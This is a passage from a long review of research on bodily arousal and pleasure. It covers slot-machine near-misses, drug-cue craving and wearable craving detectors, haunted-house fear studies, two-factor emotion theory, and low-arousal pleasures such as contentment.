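A person who wants to continue will not necessarily play more. Barton and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, 41 of which covered near-misses, and found mixed evidence on behaviour. Three studies linked near-misses to longer sessions, while three others found no effect on how many times people gambled. One study found larger bets after near-misses, one found smaller bets and one found no difference. The review is useful, but its details need checking. For example, it reports that Sharman and Clark found more brow activity after wins, when they found less.

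Pisklak and colleagues criticise the two experiments that researchers cite most often as evidence that near-misses make people play longer. In one, Kassinove and Schare had people play a machine on which 15, 30 or 45 per cent of spins were near-misses. They then removed all wins and near-misses and counted how many more spins people made. The averages were 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7, which is the source of the common claim that near-misses work best at about 30 per cent. But the standard deviation in the middle group was 11.5, larger than the average, so a few very persistent players could have produced the result. It is also odd to credit near-misses with keeping people playing after they had been removed. Another team tried to reproduce the finding in three experiments, and only one showed an effect, with 66 per cent as the most effective rate.

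In the other experiment, Côté and colleagues gave players 48 spins with 12 near-misses and 9 wins, and placed a near-miss before every win. A near-miss was therefore followed by a win 75 per cent of the time. Continuing after a near-miss made sense in that game, but on a real slot machine a near-miss does not make a win on the next spin more likely.

Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own test with students. Each play cost 5 cents and a win paid 40. Three circles turning red from left to right signalled a win. After 300 plays, the wins stopped without warning. Some students then saw near-misses, in which only the last circle failed to turn red. Others saw far misses, in which the first circle failed to turn red, so the loss was clear from the start. The researchers measured how long students kept paying to play.

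Of 296 students, 178 stayed long enough to reach this stage, and the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.15). In a Bayesian analysis, the results were about 2.4 times as likely if near-misses had no effect as if they had one, which is weak evidence for no effect. Two similar experiments with eight pigeons each were also inconclusive.

A third pigeon experiment raised doubts about the method. The researchers taught the birds that a coloured light meant food, and confirmed that the birds responded to it. But when food stopped coming, showing the light did not make them peck for longer. A test that cannot detect the effect of a known food signal may also miss a real effect of near-misses. This weakens the students' result, and also the earlier studies, which used the same kind of test.

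In the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*, Pisklak says that casinos have many other ways of keeping people playing, and calls for replications, especially with problem gamblers. More recently, in *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling*, Palmer used a systematic procedure to choose which influential gambling findings most needed replicating, and selected the near-miss effect. Palmer, Ferrari and Clark published the resulting series of online replications in 2024. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, from 2026, still presents the older 30 per cent figure as established.

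A slot machine company that used skin conductance to choose between designs would have reason to add near-misses up to the legal limit, even if players enjoyed the game no more and played no longer. This is true on both Dixon's and Hultman's figures. On Dixon's, turning 24 ordinary losses into near-misses would add about 19 microsiemens to a player's total response over a session, if each near-miss kept its full effect. Turning them into small wins would add about 0.4, and the company would have to pay for the wins. On Hultman's figures, near-misses have a much smaller effect, and wins are more arousing than either kind of loss. But near-misses still raise skin conductance above the level of a full miss, and they cost the company nothing.

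## Drug cues and craving: the body's response to wanting before anything is enjoyed

A near-miss arouses a gambler after the reels have stopped, but the sight of a cigarette can arouse a smoker before she lights it. Addiction researchers call this response to the cigarette cue reactivity. They have measured it in smokers, drinkers and users of cocaine, heroin and cannabis, usually while asking how much they crave the drug.

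### A pencil and a cigarette

In a typical experiment, the smoker from the earlier example would sit in a quiet room with sensors for heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature. After a few minutes' rest, she would rate her craving from 0 to 10, hold and look at a pencil for about a minute, then rate her craving again. After another rest, she would do the same with a cigarette. Half the volunteers would get the cigarette first, because craving can linger and affect the response to the next object. For a drinker, the objects would be a glass of beer and a glass of water. Some researchers use photographs, films or imagined scenes instead of real objects.

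The pencil controls for the effects of picking something up and being watched. Suppose the smoker's pulse rises from 68 to 70 beats per minute with the pencil and from 68 to 74 with the cigarette. Her heart-rate reactivity to the cigarette is the difference between the two rises, 6 − 2 = 4 beats per minute.

People seem to learn this response by using the drug. In one experiment, cocaine-related material produced bodily responses in patients who had abused cocaine, but not in people who had never used cocaine or opiates.

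### Craving changes more than the body does

Carter and Tiffany (1999), in *Meta-analysis of cue-reactivity in addiction research*, pooled 41 studies of smokers and of people addicted to alcohol, cocaine or heroin. They expressed each result as an effect size, the average difference between the drug-related and neutral conditions divided by a measure of the readings' spread. The last column of the table converts these effect sizes into the chance that a reading taken with the drug cue is higher than one taken with the neutral object, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The conversion assumes that both sets of readings follow bell curves of equal width.

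| Measure | Effect size | Chance of a higher reading with the drug cue |
|---|---|---|
| Reported craving | +0.92 | 74% |
| Sweat-gland activity | +0.40 | 61% |
| Heart rate | +0.26 | 57% |
| Skin temperature | −0.24 | 43% |

The effect of drug cues on craving was more than twice their effect on sweat and about three and a half times their effect on heart rate. The effect size for craving was 0.53 in people addicted to alcohol and between 1.18 and 1.29 in the other groups.

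Part of the gap may come from the method. A volunteer who is handed a cigarette and then asked about craving can guess what the researcher expects, and she may adjust her answer. Her sweating is harder to control, but it also changes with a deep breath or a passing thought. That extra variation reduces the effect size even if the cigarette does affect her sweating.

*A Meta-Analysis of Cue Reactivity in Tobacco Cigarette Smokers* (Betts, Dowd and colleagues, 2021) analysed 249 effect sizes from 128 publications and found that reported craving was a strong measure of the response to smoking cues. The size of the response was not significantly related to how many cigarettes people smoked a day or whether they had recently gone without. A smoker who has just put out a cigarette may therefore still react to the sight of another.

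*Craving cannabis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 393 participants, reports an effect size of 0.47 for cannabis cues compared with neutral ones. That figure combines craving ratings with heart rate, skin conductance, skin temperature, blood pressure and the P3 brain response, so it cannot show whether the physiological responses match the ratings.

*The cue availability paradigm* describes an experiment that varied smokers' chance of getting a cigarette from 0 to 100 per cent. This affected their craving, mood, skin conductance and the time they took to reach for the cigarette. But there were few correlations between these measures, so the smokers who sweated most were not reliably the ones who reported the strongest craving.

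### Do cues and craving predict drug use?

Psychologists have long disputed whether craving comes before a relapse or people can relapse without feeling it. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* reviews that debate for opioids and cites several studies in which craving mattered. For example, heroin-dependent inpatients who later relapsed had reported stronger craving in moments of temptation than those who did not.

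The same review cites Vafaie and Kober's 2022 meta-analysis, the broadest evidence on whether drug cues and craving predict later drug use. It combined 237 studies, with 51,788 participants in total, that measured cues or craving at one time and drug use at a later time. On average, a one-unit increase in a cue or craving measure went with 2.05 times the odds of later use or relapse. Multiplying the odds by 2.05 raises a 20 per cent chance of smoking tomorrow to about 34 per cent.

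The true figure may be lower, because researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no link. A statistical correction for missing studies reduced the odds ratio to 1.31, which would raise a 20 per cent chance only to about 25 per cent. The uncorrected correlation averaged about 0.2, so these measures explain about 4 per cent of the variation in later drug use.

Craving ratings given in the presence of a drug cue had the strongest link with later drug use, with an odds ratio of 3.01, compared with 2.15 for bodily and brain responses to cues. These figures come from different sets of studies and their margins of error overlap, but asking people about craving probably predicts use better than measuring those responses. A single question about craving predicted drug use about as well as a longer questionnaire.

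A measure can predict smoking without measuring how much the smoker enjoys it. In the ten-year study of drinkers described earlier, wanting grew while liking stayed level, so a good predictor of how much someone will drink could rise for years without any increase in pleasure.

### A foretaste or a preparation

Conklin and Tiffany (2002) describe responses to drug cues as learned reactions like those Pavlov studied. Repeated use links the sight of a cigarette with nicotine, so the sight alone produces a response. In a 1990 study by O'Brien and colleagues, cocaine users reacted less after repeatedly seeing cocaine-related material without getting the drug.

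There are two main accounts of what the body has learned when it responds to a drug cue. In one, the response is a weak version of the drug's own effect. In the other, the body prepares for the drug by changing in the opposite direction, which would reduce the disturbance when the drug arrives. If the drug does not arrive, nothing offsets this change, and it may feel like withdrawal.

The two accounts predict opposite signals, but the predictions depend on the drug. The table simplifies each drug's usual effects on the body.

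| Drug | Effect of the drug | A foretaste would cause | A preparation would cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine or cocaine | faster heart, cooler skin | faster heart, cooler skin | slower heart, warmer skin |
| Heroin | slower heart, warmer skin | slower heart, warmer skin | faster heart, cooler skin |
| Alcohol | faster heart, warmer skin | faster heart, warmer skin | slower heart, cooler skin |

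Carter and Tiffany found that drug cues generally sped up the heart, increased sweating and cooled the skin. In smokers or cocaine users, this response would look like an early version of the drug's effects. In heroin users, it would look like the body preparing to counteract the drug. In drinkers, the faster heart rate would support the first explanation and the cooler skin the second.

Ordinary arousal would also explain the pattern. A person about to give a speech also has a faster pulse, sweatier hands and colder fingers. The smoker may be excited by the cigarette, frustrated that she cannot light it, or trying to resist it, and the sensors would record much the same change. The choice between the two accounts matters for pleasure because a drug-like response could be pleasant, but a withdrawal-like one would not be.

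### Is craving pleasant?

Some researchers class craving as a positive emotion because it draws people towards something they expect to enjoy. Clinicians usually describe it differently, and *The Craving-Manager smartphone app designed to diagnose substance use/addictive disorders*, for example, defines it as an unwanted, persistent and intense desire. Both descriptions can fit the same person at different times. A smoker may find wanting a cigarette pleasant just before having one and miserable on a long train journey.

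A person's attitude to the drug also seems to affect their response to cues. *Neural Responses to Smoking Stimuli Are Influenced by Smokers' Attitudes* summarises earlier experiments in which smoking cues weakened the startle blink in smokers who did not want to quit. A weaker blink is usually a sign of a pleasant state. The cues weakened the blink less in smokers who were keen to quit, but raised their heart rates and feelings of guilt more.

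These smokers' ratings of the cues were less consistent. In two studies, smokers who wanted to quit and smokers who did not gave similar ratings of craving, pleasantness and arousal. In a third, those with little wish to quit found the cues more pleasant and less arousing. If that result is right, the smokers who enjoyed the cues most were also the calmest, and looking for the highest arousal would have identified those who enjoyed the cues less.

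*Facial expression analysis and machine learning for objective assessment of alcohol craving* reports that people addicted to nicotine may raise the corners of the mouth and lower the brows when they encounter a smoking cue. The paper interprets this expression as a sign of conflict between craving and the wish to stop.

### What 362 smokers' blinks and faces showed

*Appetitive responses toward smoking‐related stimuli in abstinence‐motivated, non‐deprived individuals* (Motka, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test. It studied 362 smokers who had enrolled in a programme to help them quit and who smoked about 19 cigarettes a day on average. They could smoke freely beforehand, and most had done so about half an hour earlier. The researchers recorded brow and cheek activity and the startle blink while the smokers looked at smoking-related, neutral, pleasant and unpleasant pictures.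 Facial recordings were usable for 300 people and blink recordings for 180.

| | Smoking pictures | Neutral pictures | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving (1–9) | 4.60 | 2.59 | yes |
| Arousal (1–9) | 3.56 | 2.84 | yes |
| Unpleasantness (1–9) | 3.87 | 3.55 | yes |
| Startle blink | 32.9 | 36.1 | yes |
| Brow activity | 0.14 | 0.12 | no (p = 0.06) |
| Cheek activity | −0.005 | 0.06 | no (p = 0.27) |

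The smokers rated the smoking pictures as slightly less pleasant than the neutral ones, yet the smoking pictures weakened their blink by about 9 per cent, which would normally suggest the opposite. Their brow and cheek responses did not clearly differ between the two sets of pictures. In a sorting task, they were about 64 milliseconds faster when smoking shared a response key with negative words than with positive words.

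The blink may have weakened because the pictures attracted the smokers, even though the smokers did not enjoy them. That would support the earlier doubt about whether a small blink shows liking or only an urge to approach. The pictures may also have held the smokers' attention, leaving less for the noise. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but stronger craving did not go with a weaker blink, which is slight evidence against the first.

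Craving was associated with a more relaxed brow and a more active cheek, although neither link was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. So a slight smile at a cigarette could come from wanting it, as with the chocolate milk in the experiment by Korb and colleagues.

Motka and colleagues regard their results as evidence against the theory that drug cues trigger an increasingly strong "wanting" in the brain's reward system. In brain scans of 113 smokers, the striatum was slightly less active during smoking pictures than during neutral ones, while some areas involved in sensation and movement were more active. They suggest that heavy smokers smoke largely out of habit. The participants had just smoked and were trying to quit, and Motka and colleagues accept that either fact may have weakened the response. However, the theory predicts that cues can trigger "wanting"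 without conscious craving, so the recent cigarette only partly defends it against these results.

The blink results are also hard to apply to individuals. A person's blinks during smoking pictures were very consistent, with a reliability of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. But the difference between smoking and neutral trials had a reliability of at most 0.35 for the blink, face and brain measures, which is too low for a clinic to tell which of two smokers was more strongly drawn to cigarettes.

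### Detecting craving from the wrist

Wearable devices may detect drug use more easily than craving, because a drug can change how a person moves, while craving has no such outward sign. *Enhancing Interpretable, Transparent, and Unobtrusive Detection of Acute Marijuana Intoxication* (2025) cites a laboratory study of 10 people in which software identified cannabis use with 92 per cent accuracy from smartphone recordings of their walk.

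*An ideographic study into physiology, alcohol craving and lapses* tracked people's alcohol craving and bodily signals for a hundred days and found that skin conductance measured by a wristband rarely rose with reported craving. The study suggests that the wristband was part of the reason, because the wrist responds differently from the fingers and the device reliably detects only strong, sustained stress. That would explain why it missed milder craving, but people are willing to wear this kind of sensor all day.

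Chest straps record heartbeats more accurately. In *Using Passive Sensing to Isolate a Biosignature for Craving*, Mei, Emery and Eddie (2026) gave them to 40 people in their first year of recovery from alcohol use disorder. Over four days, the participants rated their craving from 0 to 10 in 400 phone surveys, some at random times and some when they felt stressed or tempted. The researchers calculated heart-rate variability (HRV) over the five minutes before each survey.

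The study used three measures of HRV, all of which mainly reflect parasympathetic activity. When participants craved alcohol more than usual, one measure was higher, one was lower and the third showed no clear link to craving. The measure that was lower, SD1, is almost exactly the RMSSD from the earlier worked example divided by √2. Each extra millisecond of SD1 was associated with about 3 per cent less craving.

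Mei and colleagues suggest that the opposite results reflect different features of the heart's rhythm. But the three measures usually rise and fall together, and the researchers put them all in one statistical model. Closely related measures can get opposite signs in such a model even when, taken separately, they are not linked to craving in opposite directions. The result for the measure that rose also contains an error or a rounding problem. The reported ratio of 1.01 per unit lies outside its confidence interval of 1.001 to 1.002. For a rise of 100 units, a ratio of 1.01 implies 2.7 times as much craving, while the interval implies only 11 to 22 per cent more.

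The study did not adjust for physical activity or stress, so the links may not be specific to craving. People with lower average HRV did not crave alcohol significantly more than others.

Some treatment programmes already use a craving detector. Feldman, Eugene and colleagues (2026) tested one called RAE Health in *User experience and real-world implementation of a peer-integrated digital health intervention*. Its software analyses movement, heart rate and HRV from a Garmin watch. When it detects possible stress or craving, it alerts the wearer and asks them to confirm or deny it. The wearer can then write in a journal or do a breathing exercise. A recovery worker can follow the wearer's stress and craving data on another app.

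In earlier tests by the same group, the software classified stress with 71.6 per cent accuracy and craving with 71.0 per cent. In daily life, the share of craving alerts that are correct depends on how often people crave the drug. Suppose a wearer craves it in 10 of the 200 five-minute periods in her day, and the software is right 71 per cent of the time whether or not she is craving it. It would detect about 7 of the 10 periods but also give about 55 false alarms, so only about 11 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

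Telling craving from stress is harder still, because the two often occur together. Carreiro, Chintha and colleagues (2020), in *Wearable sensor-based detection of stress and craving in patients during treatment*, tried to separate them with a wearable sensor. But *Digital detection of craving and stress for individuals in recovery*, an interview study with 31 clients and 11 treatment providers, notes that stress can itself bring on craving. The system recorded craving less often than stress, and the researchers could not tell whether craving was rarer, harder to put a number on, or too shameful to admit. RAE Health also has labels for stress and craving but none for enjoyment. If a wearer's heart races from excitement at a party, the software can only label it stress or craving, or ignore it, and she has to correct the mistake herself.

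Clients in Feldman's study rated the system 3.37 out of 4 on average, though their watches were connected on only 13.8 of the 30 days. In the interviews, clients said the system made them more aware of their own state, and a prompt could do that even if the sensor were wrong. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the sensor adds. A trial could test this by sending some clients alerts when the software detects craving and others the same number of alerts at random times.

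## Haunted houses and horror: fear that people pay for and enjoy

Software that classifies a racing heart as stress or craving would misclassify many haunted house visitors, who paid in the hope of being frightened. Americans spend as much as $300 to $500 million a season on such attractions, according to KBIA's *Don't be scared* (2026). Psychologists call the mixture of fear and enjoyment that visitors seek "recreational fear". Film clips shown in a laboratory usually cause only mild fear, but haunted house visitors scream, run and laugh, so researchers can record strong arousal in people who have agreed to feel it.

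### Heart monitors in a Danish haunted house

In 2020, Marc Malmdorf Andersen and colleagues at Aarhus University published a field study of Dystopia, a haunted house with nearly 50 rooms in the Danish town of Vejle. The Association for Psychological Science's *Haunted House Researchers Investigate Playing with Fear* describes how the team fitted 110 visitors with heart-rate monitors and filmed them in the most frightening rooms so that independent coders could analyse their reactions. Afterwards, the visitors rated their fear and enjoyment for the whole house and for three jump scares, including one in which a man wearing a pig's head chased them with a chainsaw.

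Warren (2020), in *Not too scary, not too tame*, reports that enjoyment of the jump scares rose with fear up to about 6 on a scale from 0 to 9, then fell. Statisticians call this shape an inverted U. A simple equation with a peak at 6 shows what it implies:

enjoyment = 8 − 0.15 × (fear − 6)²

Only the position of the peak comes from the study, and the curve's height and steepness are invented. On this curve, a visitor who rated her fear at 0 would rate her enjoyment at 2.6, and a visitor at the peak would rate hers at 8. Visitors who rated their fear at 3 and 9 would both rate their enjoyment at about 6.7, but the first would enjoy a scarier house more and the second would enjoy one less.

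The shape of the relationship between fear and enjoyment is better established than its strength. Warren calls the relationship significant, but 110 visitors rating three scares produce up to 330 pairs of ratings. If those pairs were independent, a link that explained little more than 1 per cent of the variation in enjoyment could be statistically significant. The peak is also an average, and the Association for Psychological Science notes that the line between fun and unpleasantness varies from person to person. The researchers also did not control how scared each visitor became, so something else, such as experience of horror, could have influenced both ratings.

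According to the Recreational Fear Lab's *New Publication*, a summary by Andersen's own research group, visitors' fear rose linearly with the size of their large-scale heart-rate fluctuations. Enjoyment was highest when small-scale fluctuations, which happen over a few seconds, were moderate, and lower when they were smaller or larger. Very roughly, a pulse that climbs from 90 to 130 over several minutes has a large-scale fluctuation, while one that stays near 100 but wavers by a few beats has small-scale ones.

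Large, slow changes in pulse were therefore a sign of fear in these results, and enjoyment was highest with a moderate amount of wavering. An app that maximised either kind of fluctuation would eventually push visitors past the point of greatest enjoyment. The recordings also reflect the physical effort of walking through the house and running from a chainsaw.

An earlier experiment at Dystopia suggests that people can be satisfied with different amounts of fear. *The sweet spot of fear* (Rhodes, 2021) describes how researchers asked 280 visitors in 2016 either to maximise their fear or to limit it. The first group felt much more fear, but both groups were equally satisfied. The groups may have been on opposite sides of the peak, or people may enjoy a fright more when they can adjust it. Satisfaction with a visit may also differ from enjoyment of a particular scare.

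### Mood after an extreme attraction

In a 2019 paper in *Emotion*, Margee Kerr, Greg Siegle and Jahala Orsini studied a harsher attraction, the Basement at ScareHouse in Pittsburgh. *Deliberately scaring ourselves can calm the brain* (Jarrett, 2018) reports that visitors paid $31 for actors to hood them, give them mild electric shocks, pretend to stab them and lock them in a coffin. The researchers gave questionnaires to 262 ticket-holders before and after a visit of about 35 minutes.

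According to TIME, about half the visitors reported a better mood afterwards, 33 per cent no significant change and 17 per cent a worse mood. Fewer people felt anxious or tired than before. Kerr (2018) reports in *Why is it fun to be frightened?* that people who felt happy afterwards tended to rate the experience as highly intense and scary.

That appears to conflict with the Danish finding that too much fear reduces enjoyment, but the two teams asked different questions. Andersen's visitors rated how much they enjoyed particular scares, while Kerr's rated their mood after the visit. People who buy tickets to an attraction that includes electric shocks probably also like stronger fear than most people do.

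The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Visitors filled in the first questionnaire just before going in, when many were probably nervous, and simply finishing the visit would have relieved them. Those who began more stressed, tired or bored improved most, but people who report an unusually bad mood tend to report a more ordinary one later, whatever happens in between.

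The researchers also recorded brain activity before and after the visit, with usable recordings from about 80 people. Among those whose mood improved, the brain reacted less to a series of mental and emotional tasks after the visit than before it. Kerr's team suggests that intense fear may shift people's sense of what is stressful, much as a cold house feels warm to someone who has been standing in the snow. They describe the work as exploratory because they made many statistical comparisons, and some apparent patterns could be due to chance.

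### Sweat among friends

In *Physiological Responses to a Haunted-House Threat Experience*, Tashjian, Fedrigo and colleagues (2022) used wristbands to measure the skin conductance of 156 adults as they toured a haunted house in small groups for 30 minutes. The 17 rooms included a simulated suffocation, a speeding car and a firing squad that shot pellets, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Haunted-House Experience Scares Up Interesting Insights on the Body’s Reaction to Threats*. Before the tour, visitors rated how much fear they expected to feel, and afterwards they rated how much they had felt, both from 1 to 10.

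Unexpected attacks caused larger and more frequent brief sweat responses than predictable attacks did. Visitors who reported more fear also had more frequent responses. The slowly changing level of skin conductance was higher in people who had more friends in their group. Tashjian interprets this as contagion, meaning that the body responds to friends' signs of fear. But friends also joke, talk and egg one another on, which could raise skin conductance, and fear ratings don't measure how much of the extra arousal was fun.

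The finding has led to opposite advice about going with friends. *Pandora's Box*, a 2022 column of research summaries, interpreted the extra arousal as extra fright and advised readers who dislike being scared not to visit a haunted house with a friend. Kerr recommends gathering friends because sharing a thrilling experience can make it more fun.

Excélsior's *¿Por qué nos gusta tener miedo si nuestro cuerpo intenta evitarlo?* describes a more recent study of 347 people who went through a group horror experience, 254 of whom provided usable heart data. Heart rates were more closely synchronised between people who were already socially close. This could reflect shared feeling, or friends walking together, screaming together and looking at the same things.

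Jane Wiley and colleagues ran five studies at a Florida haunted attraction over three Halloween seasons, according to Qazinform's *Shared scares may bring people closer*. In the first four, visitors who reported more fear and more physical contact were more likely to say the attraction had brought them closer to their companions. But when the researchers compared closeness ratings from before and after the visit, they found little or no change. In interviews for the fifth study, visitors described retelling the scares and laughing about them afterwards. The researchers think the bonding may happen then, when a sensor worn only inside the attraction would not record it.

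In *Metacognitive Recall of Naturalistic Experiences*, a study of haunted-house visitors, heart rate predicted how intense people's negative feelings were, both at the time and a week later. But people who labelled an event as frightening when they recalled it remembered more fear than they had reported at the time, and people who labelled it as not frightening remembered less.

### Benign masochism and the conditions for enjoyment

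Fear alone does not explain who likes horror. In a survey of Americans by Mathias Clasen, also of the Recreational Fear Lab, 55 per cent enjoyed horror, 28 per cent did not and 17 per cent were undecided. Rhodes reports that people who loved horror and people who hated it expected to feel similar levels of fear, but those who loved it expected much more joy. These were predictions rather than measurements, but they suggest that even a perfect fear sensor would do little to distinguish the two groups.

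The psychologist Paul Rozin calls the enjoyment of such experiences benign masochism. In *Glad to be Sad, and Other Examples of Benign Masochism* (2013), he and his colleagues asked students and online workers about 29 activities that people initially find unpleasant. Substantial numbers enjoyed them, and the activities fell into groups such as fear, sadness, disgust, pain, exhaustion and the burn of hot spices. Rozin proposes that the body reacts as if it were in danger while the mind knows that it is safe, and that people enjoy having fooled their bodies as a form of mastery.

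The theory explains why a pounding heart is pleasant on a roller coaster and terrible in a skidding car, but not why some people enjoy the mismatch and others hate it. It also predicts that the pleasure disappears when a person stops believing she is safe. This may be why enjoyment falls at the highest levels of fear, though Warren notes that visitors might instead feel overwhelmed or find the physical signs of fear unpleasant.

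Rhodes describes another explanation for the peak, from the philosopher Mark Miller. He argues that people feel good when they improve more than expected at predicting what will happen. They have nothing to learn in a house with no surprises and no chance to improve in one with constant, chaotic surprises. This would explain an inverted U without appealing to danger, and it would apply equally to peekaboo and to rhythms that stray slightly from the beat.

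Kerr's first condition for enjoying fear is choice, and she advises people not to drag along an unwilling friend. Her data cannot test whether choice matters, since all 262 volunteers had bought tickets. Haunted houses are also designed so that visitors know they are safe. At Markoff's Haunted Forest in Maryland, for example, each scene has an emergency radio in case a visitor falls or an actor needs help. Visitors can also control how frightened they get by covering their eyes, staying at the back of the group or leaving, and the 2016 experiment at Dystopia suggests that they can do this without being less satisfied. The effect of company is harder to judge, because being with friends raises arousal as well as enjoyment.

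Relief is the last of these conditions. Kerr told TIME that people feel better after a scare much as they do when pain stops, and that the enjoyment comes mainly at the end. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, a review of research on horror films, describes an early experiment in which viewers liked suspenseful programmes more when the story was resolved. Viewers also liked unresolved programmes more when they were suspenseful, though the effect was smaller, so relief cannot be the whole explanation.

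### Do people read their feelings from the situation?

The two-factor theory of Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposes that bodily arousal is much the same in every emotion, and that people decide what they are feeling by looking for the cause of the arousal. If so, a person whose heart was pounding for no obvious reason could feel either joy or anger, depending on her surroundings.

In their 1962 experiment, Schachter and Singer told 184 male students that they were testing how a vitamin affected vision. They injected some with adrenaline and others with salt water. They told one adrenaline group that the injection would make their hearts pound and their hands shake, another that it had no side effects, and a third to expect false side effects, such as numb feet. Each student then waited with an actor, who either played with paper planes and hula hoops or became increasingly angry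 about an insulting questionnaire. The table shows the students' happiness ratings minus their irritation ratings, on a scale from −4 to 4.

| Injection and explanation | With the playful actor | With the angry actor |
|---|---|---|
| Adrenaline, true effects | 0.98 | 1.91 |
| Adrenaline, no explanation | 1.78 | 1.39 |
| Adrenaline, false effects | 1.90 | – |
| Salt water | 1.61 | 1.63 |

Among students placed with the playful actor, those without a correct explanation for their arousal were happier than those with one, as the theory predicts. But students who received salt water were almost as happy, and did not differ significantly from any of the adrenaline groups. Every group placed with the angry actor was, on average, more happy than irritated, so the experiment produced hardly any anger.

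Two studies published in 1979 tried to repeat parts of the experiment. Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo again used adrenaline and a cheerful actor, and found that unexplained arousal did not make people more cheerful. Christina Maslach produced the arousal by hypnosis, and her volunteers tended to feel bad whatever the actor's mood. Unexplained arousal therefore seems somewhat unpleasant in itself. In a 1983 review, Rainer Reisenzein concluded that the best-supported part of the theory was the narrower claim that arousal from an unrelated source can strengthen an emotion when people attribute the arousal to the wrong cause.

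The best-known evidence for that claim comes from Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron. In 1974 they had a woman interview men on two bridges near Vancouver. One was the Capilano suspension bridge, which sways 230 feet above rocks and rapids, and the other was a solid bridge 10 feet above a shallow tributary. She asked each man to write a short story about a picture and offered him her phone number in case he had questions. Nine of the 18 men who took the number on the high bridge phoned her, compared with 2 of 16 on the low one. The men on the high bridge also wrote stories with more sexual content.

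Those numbers are small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of 0.03 for the difference in calls, and one fewer call from the high-bridge group would have raised it to 0.06. The men who chose the high bridge may also have been bolder. To address this, Dutton and Aron compared men on the bridge with men who had crossed it at least ten minutes earlier. Of the men on the bridge, 13 of 20 phoned, compared with 7 of 23 who had already crossed.

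In 1979, Douglas Kenrick, Robert Cialdini and Darwyn Linder reported four failures to replicate the effect of fear on attraction. Kenrick and Cialdini had already proposed another explanation for the effect, that frightened people like whoever reduces their fear. A 1998 meta-analysis by Craig Foster and colleagues found that arousal increased attraction across experiments, even when people knew where the arousal came from. Fear may therefore increase attraction without people mistaking it for desire.

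According to Dolf Zillmann's theory of excitation transfer, arousal fades slowly, people often feel calm before their bodies have calmed down, and the leftover arousal can intensify their next emotion. In 1975, Joanne Cantor, Zillmann and Jennings Bryant had men pedal an exercise bicycle and then watch an erotic film. Men who watched it immediately after exercising, when they knew why their hearts were racing, did not find it more exciting than men who had fully recovered. Men who watched it a little later, when they were still aroused but believed they had recovered, found it more exciting than the fully recovered men did.

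The theory predicts that leftover fear makes a good ending to a horror experience more pleasurable. That fits Kerr's finding that people who rated the experience as scarier were happier afterwards. It fits less well with Andersen's finding that enjoyment peaked at moderate fear, although those visitors were rating the scare itself, not the relief afterwards.

Leftover arousal can strengthen either liking or dislike, depending on what a person is reacting to. In a 1981 experiment by Gregory White and colleagues, men ran on the spot for either two minutes or 15 seconds and then watched a video of a woman. The longer run made them like her more when she had been made up to look attractive, and less when she had been made up to look unattractive.

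*Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* (2026) lists rival theories in which bodily changes come before conscious feelings, after them, or at the same time, and notes that researchers have not settled the question. The argument about pulse and enjoyment does not depend on which theory is right. Even if people rarely mistake the source of their arousal, the visitor's pulse does not show whether she chose the fright or believes she is safe.

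### Removing fear, or adding more

If a digital assistant had treated high arousal as distress, it might have cancelled every visit to the Basement. On Kerr's figures, that would have deprived about 130 of the 262 visitors of an evening that left them in a better mood, and spared about 45 an evening that left them in a worse one. To tell the two groups apart by pulse, the assistant would first have to learn how each person's pulse related to their mood, which would mean asking them.

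Treating arousal as proof of fun also causes problems. In *The role of excitement and enjoyment*, 558 people rated scenes from horror films, and disgust lowered their enjoyment but not their excitement, so a director who edited by excitement would have no reason to cut the gore. Fear can also outlast the film. The review of horror research describes 530 papers that students wrote about their experiences of horror films, in which about 46 per cent reported disturbed sleep and 75 per cent reported anxiety. Students may have chosen their worst experiences, so these figures do not show how often horror films have such effects. But a monitor worn only in the cinema would miss this harm, which would come hours later.

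Some horror makers want to adjust how frightened people are during the experience, and the Recreational Fear Lab ran a project in 2022 that combined virtual reality, machine learning and bodily measures of fear and enjoyment. Danish nursery and kindergarten teachers already make such adjustments without sensors. Rhodes reports that they frighten children with stories, chasing games and hide-and-seek, watch how the children respond, and calm down any child who is no longer having fun.

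## Calm and contentment: pleasant states that arousal signals miss

Calm, contentment and relief are pleasant states with low arousal. On Russell's circle, calm is about as pleasant as excitement. A haunted house visitor who enjoyed being chased may also enjoy sitting on her sofa two hours later, when her pulse is back to its resting rate.

Psychologists long neglected calm and contentment, partly because of how they asked about feelings. The most influential questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS, 1988), measures positive feeling with ten words, including "active", "alert", "excited" and "enthusiastic", but not "calm" or "content".

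### Eleven positive emotions

Behnke, Kreibig and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomic nervous system activity during positive emotions*, pooled 686 effect sizes from 120 articles with 6,546 participants. The experiments tried to elicit one of eleven emotions: amusement, awe, contentment, craving, excitement, gratitude, joy, pride, sexual desire, love for a caregiver, and the tenderness people feel for the young. On average, these emotions increased autonomic activity weakly or not at all, and results varied widely. Because the existing studies have many limitations, the researchers describe their conclusions as hypotheses for others to test. Sylvia Kreibig had argued in a 2010 review that emotions do have distinct bodily patterns.

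The list includes craving and sexual desire, which are forms of wanting. If they produce stronger bodily responses than contentment does, the average overstates how much a quiet pleasure would change a sensor reading.

An average near zero can also hide emotions that push the signals in opposite directions. The textbook chapter *Positive Emotions* (Yarwood, 2021) summarises Kreibig's earlier findings by emotion. Contentment slowed the heart and breathing, lowered skin conductance and raised heart-rate variability (HRV). Relief at avoiding an electric shock also lowered skin conductance and slowed breathing, and people sighed often. Joy raised both heart rate and skin conductance. A device that treated a rising signal as enjoyment would therefore register joy as an increase in enjoyment, and contentment and relief as decreases.

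### Panoramas and vacuum cleaners

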